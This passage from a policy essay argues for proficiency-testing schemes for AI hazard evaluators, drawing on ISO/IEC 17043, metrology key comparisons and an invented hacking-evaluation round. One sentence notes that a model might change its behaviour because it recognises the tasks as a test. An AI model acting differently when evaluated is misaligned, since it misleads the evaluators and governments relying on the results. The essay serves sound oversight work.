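Adding questions averages out the last term but not necessarily the others. Each question usually has only one wording, so evaluators can separate the effect of wording from capability only by assuming that wording effects average to zero.

Evaluators can handle differences in wording and settings by stating them, as metrologists do with the temperature of a steel rod, but they still have to decide what to infer from the result. Suppose a hacking task requires a model to find a flaw and then exploit it. One model finds 90% of the flaws but can't exploit any, and another can do neither, so both score 0%. They are equally capable if capability means the average score, but if it means a set of separate skills, the first model only needs to learn to exploit flaws to become dangerous.

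Perrier's approach also requires a scale to preserve order, a condition that capability may not meet. If A is at least as capable as B and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Averaging scores always produces an order, but that order depends on how much weight each task gets. This may hardly matter for a narrow ability, but it could for "hacking ability" as a whole.

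The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Perrier accepts that what counts as capability depends on how evaluators measure it, and wants to borrow from psychometrics, the field that Jo and Wilson draw on. Jo and Wilson regard no single theory as best and ask evaluators to state which one they are using, but they don't say that measurement is impossible. Fithian's curve is an example of progress without a complete theory, since Fithian used data to test and correct one assumption behind a popular scale.

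The history of HbA1c favours starting with a convention, but the diabetes trial gave that convention a known medical meaning from the start. AI evaluators have no such trial connecting a hacking score to actual break-ins, and even the link to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on Naam's own conversion between scales. Evaluators could agree perfectly on a model's horizon and still not know which of these figures better predicts what the model would do when used by an attacker.

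## What a proficiency-testing scheme for AI hazard evaluators would contain

Evaluators can only find out whether they agree if they test the same thing, which they rarely do. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations, only one organisation had reported a result. Where more than one had, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

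A proficiency test would deliberately create the missing overlap. However, ISO/IEC warns that such a test needs valid methods, suitable items and enough participants to be commercially viable, and that new fields may lack these. AI hazard evaluators have suitable items, at least for hacking, but there are few evaluators and they still dispute the methods.

### Who could run it

Under ISO/IEC 17043, the provider must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality, and must keep checking whether its relationships, including shared staff and funding, threaten that impartiality. It can outsource services such as computing, but it must design the scheme, evaluate the participants and authorise the reports itself.

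No organisation is ready to run such a scheme for AI. The international network of government institutes has experience of joint testing and a coordinator (the United Kingdom for 2026), according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. But its members would also be the scheme's main participants. Adan and colleagues found that in every joint exercise the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools, so in a proficiency test they would have been assessing their own work.

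The American standards institute, NIST, has expertise in reference materials, but it also houses the American AI institute, another likely participant. ISO/IEC allows such a tie if the provider removes or minimises its effect, so NIST could run a round without its own evaluators taking part. An existing proficiency testing company would be more independent, but it would have to hire people who understand AI agents, because outside advisers can help with the design but can't take charge of it. For a first round, an institute that doesn't compete is probably the quickest option.

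### The item, the assigned value and the criteria

The best available test item is a frozen model with downloadable weights, but identical files aren't enough. ISO/IEC requires the provider to check items in their final packaging, and a model also needs software to run it. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that faults in this software, or weights stored with fewer digits, can weaken a model in ways that average scores don't reveal. It advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published ones. A provider could send participants a short set of harmless questions with an expected range of scores, and any participant whose scores fell outside that range would fix its installation before starting.

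ISO/IEC lists five sources for an assigned value: the item's preparation to a known composition, a certified reference material, one laboratory, a group of experts, and the participants. Certified AI models don't exist. A model with a planted property has a known composition in this sense, but evaluators may find planted properties easier or harder to detect than natural ones. For ordinary capabilities, the provider would have to measure the model itself or confirm the best result anyone obtains.

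The criteria for an acceptable result are the least developed part of the scheme. Ideally σ_pt would reflect what customers need, but no government has said how large an error in a hacking score it can tolerate. The tolerable error depends on how close the model is to a level of concern, as it did with rice near the legal limit. Until governments decide, a committee would have to choose σ_pt by judgement and publish it before the round.

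### Independent work, confidentiality and appeals

A provider also needs a plan to prevent collusion and falsified results. Unlike the institutes in the network's pilot, each evaluator would have to submit its results and full records before seeing anyone else's. The network's guidance recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down their planned experiments and get approval before they receive the model. A provider could collect these plans and compare them with the records.

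Participants must also treat the item like routine work. This is hard to enforce when an evaluator can improve its score by using more computing, so the provider needs to set a fixed amount. It could also ask for records of a recent ordinary evaluation to check whether the evaluator normally uses that much.

ISO/IEC requires participants' identities to be kept confidential unless they waive this, and published data must not identify them even by inference. The rice tests published every result under a code, such as laboratory 18. Codes might not be enough to conceal identities among ten AI institutes, because a distinctive scaffold or language could reveal which institute produced a result. Government institutes could agree to be named. Even coded results would improve on the network's third exercise, which did not report results by institute.

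After scoring, the provider should comment on likely causes of error and suggest improvements. The complete records of the attempts would help. Participants also need a way to appeal. ISO/IEC notes that schemes with purely statistical scoring don't usually handle appeals, but an AI round involves judgement, such as whether an agent solved a task or exploited a loophole. Someone may also find a fault in the tasks. If 5 of 100 tasks turn out to be unsolvable, the provider should drop them and rescore everyone. A participant that solved 40% of the original set would then move to 42%.

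### One round, with numbers

Suppose ten evaluators take part in a round on hacking. The provider sends them a frozen model, 100 new tasks that people have already solved, and some practice tasks. The round has four parts:

- Each evaluator marks the same 200 recorded attempts, of which 100 succeeded. ISO/IEC allows tests like this one, in which participants process supplied data.
- Each runs the common tasks with a prescribed prompt and tools, making ten attempts per task with 2.5 million tokens each.
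- Each runs them again with its own prompts and scaffold, making ten attempts per task with up to 50 million tokens each.
- Each runs its own task set with its own methods and the same limit of 50 million tokens.

The table gives invented results for five of the ten.

| Evaluator | Recorded attempts marked correctly | Common tasks, prescribed set-up | Common tasks, own set-up | Own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
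| A | 199 of 200 | 41% | 62% | 55% |
| B | 182 of 200 | 33% | 49% | 43% |
| C | 199 of 200 | 30% | 45% | 51% |
| D | 198 of 200 | 40% | 45% | 38% |
| E | 199 of 200 | 39% | 59% | 12% |
| Assigned value | 200 of 200 | 40% | 60% | None |

For the prescribed set-up, the provider itself makes 30 attempts at each task and succeeds in 40% of them. The standard uncertainty from chance is at most √(0.4 × 0.6 / 3000), or 0.9 points. If σ_pt is 3 points, this is just small enough for ordinary z-scores. B's z-score is (33 − 40)/3, or −2.3, which is questionable, and C's is −3.3, which is unsatisfactory. The other three z-scores are close to zero.

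For the evaluators' own set-ups, the provider bases the assigned value on the best result, A's 62%. Part of that may be luck, so the provider reruns A's set-up with 30 new attempts per task and sets the assigned value at the 60% it gets. It penalises only results below this value. B scores −3.7, and C and D both score −5. If a participant reports a result well above the assigned value, the provider tries to confirm it and, if it succeeds, raises the value.

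Those three scores alone would show only that B, C and D missed something, but the other parts help identify what. B's script rejected 18 of the 100 recorded successes, which is a parsing fault. Losing 18% of successes lowers 40% to 33% and 60% to 49%, so the fault explains both of B's low scores.

C marked the recordings well, so the provider compares its results task by task. C never succeeded on 25 tasks that the others solved about 40% of the time. Its environment had blocked a program that those tasks required. Losing a quarter of the tasks lowers a 40% success rate to 30% and a 60% success rate to 45%.

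D has a sound script and a working environment. But when it used its own methods and 20 times as many tokens, it gained only 5 points, while A gained 21. D's problem is weak elicitation, and it would have got a perfect score in a round that used only the prescribed set-up.

The results on the evaluators' own tasks are harder to interpret because E's 12% and A's 55% could reflect different skill or different tasks. ISO/IEC describes a design in which two laboratories each test part of the same sample, and A and E could do something similar by exchanging task sets. If A gets 13% on E's tasks and E gets 54% on A's, the gap comes from the tasks. That result would not show which task set better represents a real attack.

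Even the round as a whole cannot answer that question. Suppose none of the 100 common tasks includes a defender who notices intrusions and responds. The model might succeed in 60% of them but only 10% of the time against a defended network. All ten evaluators could report 60%, get excellent scores and give governments the same misleading figure. To find that error, the provider would need other evidence, such as experts' accounts of how attacks proceed or trials against live defenders. The round would also miss a change in the model's behaviour that affects every evaluator's results equally, such as one that occurs because the model recognizes the tasks as a test.

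### Few participants, dangerous tasks and interested developers

Perhaps ten institutes could take part. Adan and colleagues found records of eight network members running models in at least one joint exercise, but none for Kenya or Canada. Kenya had written new tasks on fraud and phishing, which the lead institute then ran. The provider could lend computing power to institutes that lack it, because otherwise a round would mostly show which institutes can afford the servers.

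Ten participants are too few for a good consensus value. If their results have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard uncertainty of a robust average is about 1.25 × 5/√10, or 2 points, but the limit for the round above is 0.9. Meeting that limit would take about 50 participants. With an independent assigned value, the provider could score even a single evaluator.

Computing would be affordable for most institutes. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, the 2,000 runs on common tasks would cost each participant at most $20,000, and the provider's 6,000 runs at most $60,000. Labour could cost more. If writing a task takes 20 hours and checking it takes 5, 130 tasks, including 30 for practice, would take 3,250 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work.

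Some tasks are too dangerous to send to participants. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI institute recommends giving data on weapons or cyberattacks only to vetted recipients with a legitimate need, and describing to everyone else how the data were made. A provider could also keep the tasks on its own servers and run scaffolds that participants submit. That protects the tasks, but evaluators who can't read the model's attempts will find it harder to improve their elicitation. Starting with hacking puzzles would be safer than starting with biology. Harmless laboratory procedures could stand in for dangerous ones, though evaluators would then need evidence that models do equally well on both.

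Developers have some of the best elicitation teams, but they are also the most awkward participants. A finding that their model is dangerous may delay its release, and they could train future models on the tasks. ISED's post recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, and that impartial bodies withhold some test data. Companies could therefore take part through the provider's servers, without getting copies of the tasks. A good score would show that a company can draw out a model's abilities when it wants to, but not that it did so with its own model, so an outside institute should still repeat some of the company's tests.

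### How national metrology institutes do it

With so few participants, most of them public bodies, national metrology institutes may offer a better model than ordinary proficiency testing. These institutes, which maintain their countries' measurement standards, had a similar problem because none ranks above the others to settle disagreements, yet an aircraft manufacturer that calibrates its instruments in one country needs customers in another to accept the results.

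In October 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries signed a Mutual Recognition Arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures, known by its French initials, CIPM. Specialist committees choose a limited number of measurements that test the main techniques in each field. For each one, the institutes take part in a key comparison, in which they measure the same or similar items and a pilot institute coordinates the work. The participants agree on a reference value, which may come from their combined results. Each institute then gets a degree of equivalence, consisting of its deviation from the reference value and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation:

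d = x − x_ref

U(d) = 2 × √(u(x)² + u(x_ref)²)

The second formula applies when the reference value is independent of the institute's own result. In the invented round, evaluator E's degree of equivalence would be −1 ± 4 points and evaluator D's would be −15 ± 4 points. The arrangement also defines a degree of equivalence between any two institutes, which for D and E would be 14 ± 4 points. A key comparison has no pass mark, and the results appear under the institutes' names.

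If a submitted result looks anomalous, the pilot institute asks the participant to check for numerical errors without revealing the anomaly's size or direction. If the participant finds none, the result stands. Under this rule, Singapore could still have found its parsing fault in 2024, but it would not have first learned that its score was lower than the others'.

Besides a good comparison, mutual recognition requires each institute to list what it can measure and with what uncertainty, run a quality system, and submit its claims to review by other institutes. The signatories then recognise one another's certificates for the listed measurements. An AI institute's entry might cover hacking tasks of up to 12 hours on open models, with results within 6 points of the best confirmed score. Another government could rely on the institute's findings in that range without repeating the tests. Institutes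 do not all have to join the same comparison, because those that take part in both a worldwide and a regional one can link the two.

The analogy is weaker in two respects. Key comparisons are for institutes that have already established their competence, which AI institutes have not done. Most metrologists can trace their results to units that exist independently of the participants, but for AI capabilities the reference value would be the best result so far, and the institutes might agree only because they had all failed to detect the same ability.

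Chemists working under CIPM often run a pilot study before a key comparison when a measurement is new. ISO/IEC also suggests trial comparisons that follow the plan of a proficiency test but don't evaluate anyone's performance. AI institutes could start with such trials and move to comparisons that name the participants once their methods are more settled. They could then supply assigned values for proficiency tests of private testing firms, which may eventually far outnumber the institutes.

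### Guidance and accreditation in late 2026

The network's guidance is a sensible basis for the simpler parts of a scheme. It covers automated tests of language models, mostly of their capabilities, by outside evaluators using existing task sets. Under the guidance, evaluators should always keep their scoring comparable, but they may have to prompt and run a model in different ways if the aim is to find its best performance. The second and third parts of the invented round use the same distinction between scoring and running a model.

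The guidance also advises evaluators not to report results on tasks they used to tune their prompts. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. If the provider divided 100 tasks this way and kept 25 for scoring, the uncertainty from chance, with ten attempts per task, would double from 1.5 to 3 points. It is therefore better to write separate practice tasks.

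The guidance leaves out much of what hazard evaluators do, including tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, expert assessments, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also doesn't explain how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. The invented hacking round would be out of scope, although many of the practices would still apply. UK AISI reports that the members will focus particularly on agents in their next guidance.

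The network built on NIST AI 800-2, American draft guidance on automated benchmarks, and took three principles from it: comparability, relevance to real use and control of costs. A companion report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, appeared in February 2026. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* explains that this report separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. NIST AI 800-3 analyses 22 AI models on three benchmarks and proposes a type of statistical model that can estimate the variation between questions and between repeated answers.

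Scoring evaluators requires distinguishing the uncertainty in a model's accuracy on a fixed set of tasks from the uncertainty in its accuracy on similar tasks in general. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 50. Every repetition gives exactly 50%, so the accuracy on this set has no uncertainty from chance. The accuracy on similar tasks in general has a standard uncertainty of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A government judging the model needs to include this 5-point uncertainty, but a proficiency-testing provider comparing two evaluators on the same tasks should leave it out because it would hide real differences between them.

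Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the network's guidance, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model, not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat the result). A proficiency test would give good evidence of reproducibility, some evidence of internal validity and hardly any of external validity. Developers' reports have been a poor basis for judging any of the three. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and no report contained all of them.

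Singapore has gone furthest in accrediting AI testers. In October 2026 it announced the first five firms accredited under a new programme, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Each firm's accreditation covers specific kinds of testing and lasts a year. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that assessors looked at the firms' competence, track record, capacity and finances. The programme covers only firms that test generative AI applications, such as a company's chatbot (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*). The published criteria don't include a proficiency test, so a customer knows that assessors approved of a firm's methods but not whether two accredited firms would get the same result. Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and adversarial testing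 for generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026).

In November 2025, BSI became the first body that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, accredited to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025). UKAS describes this as a basis for confidence in how organisations manage AI. But the certificate covers a company's policies and procedures, and a company could have excellent ones without knowing how well its model can hack.

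In the United States, the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched a non-profit institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits of the leading AI developers (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026)). Brundage calls it a think tank in *The Launch of AVERI*, so its role is to work out how auditing should function. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the paper published with the launch, proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deception. According to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*, the paper also recommends accreditation for AI auditors and an oversight body like the one for American company auditors.

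### Whether a formal scheme would be premature

Critics could object that a formal scheme might lock in methods that evaluators will soon regret. If a scheme had prescribed a budget of 2.5 million tokens two years ago, evaluators might have organised their work around it and scored well in the scheme while underestimating new models, which make better use of larger budgets. The Canadian post warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting could encourage gaming or limit innovation. By February 2026, the network's members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be.

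A scheme could also reward the wrong behaviour. Evaluators who want good scores have a reason to report results close to their colleagues', but a government needs somebody to find the worst thing a model can do. The best scores might go to the firms that prepare most carefully for the test, while an evaluator who spends a month on an unusual attack may get no credit for discovering a serious danger outside the common tasks.

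These are good objections to a scheme with one compulsory method and a consensus value, but ISO/IEC requires neither, and the rice tests used neither. In the invented round, only the second part prescribes a set-up, and it does so to find faults. The third part rewards whoever elicits the most capability from the model. A provider could also invite participants to report the most dangerous ability they found by any means, leave these reports unscored, and ask another participant to reproduce each finding.

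Waiting is also risky, because an evaluator that works alone could make a mistake like Singapore's parsing fault, without anyone noticing, on a test used to decide whether a model is safe to release. Checking scripts against recorded attempts doesn't require any agreement about elicitation, so evaluators could start scoring that part now.

Elicitation scoring should remain a trial for several rounds, with no effect on any evaluator's licence or contracts. That would give the provider time to change budgets and tasks, and find out whether evaluators who do well in one round also do well in the next with a different model. If they don't, the scores reflect luck or familiarity with one model, and an accreditation body should not rely on them.
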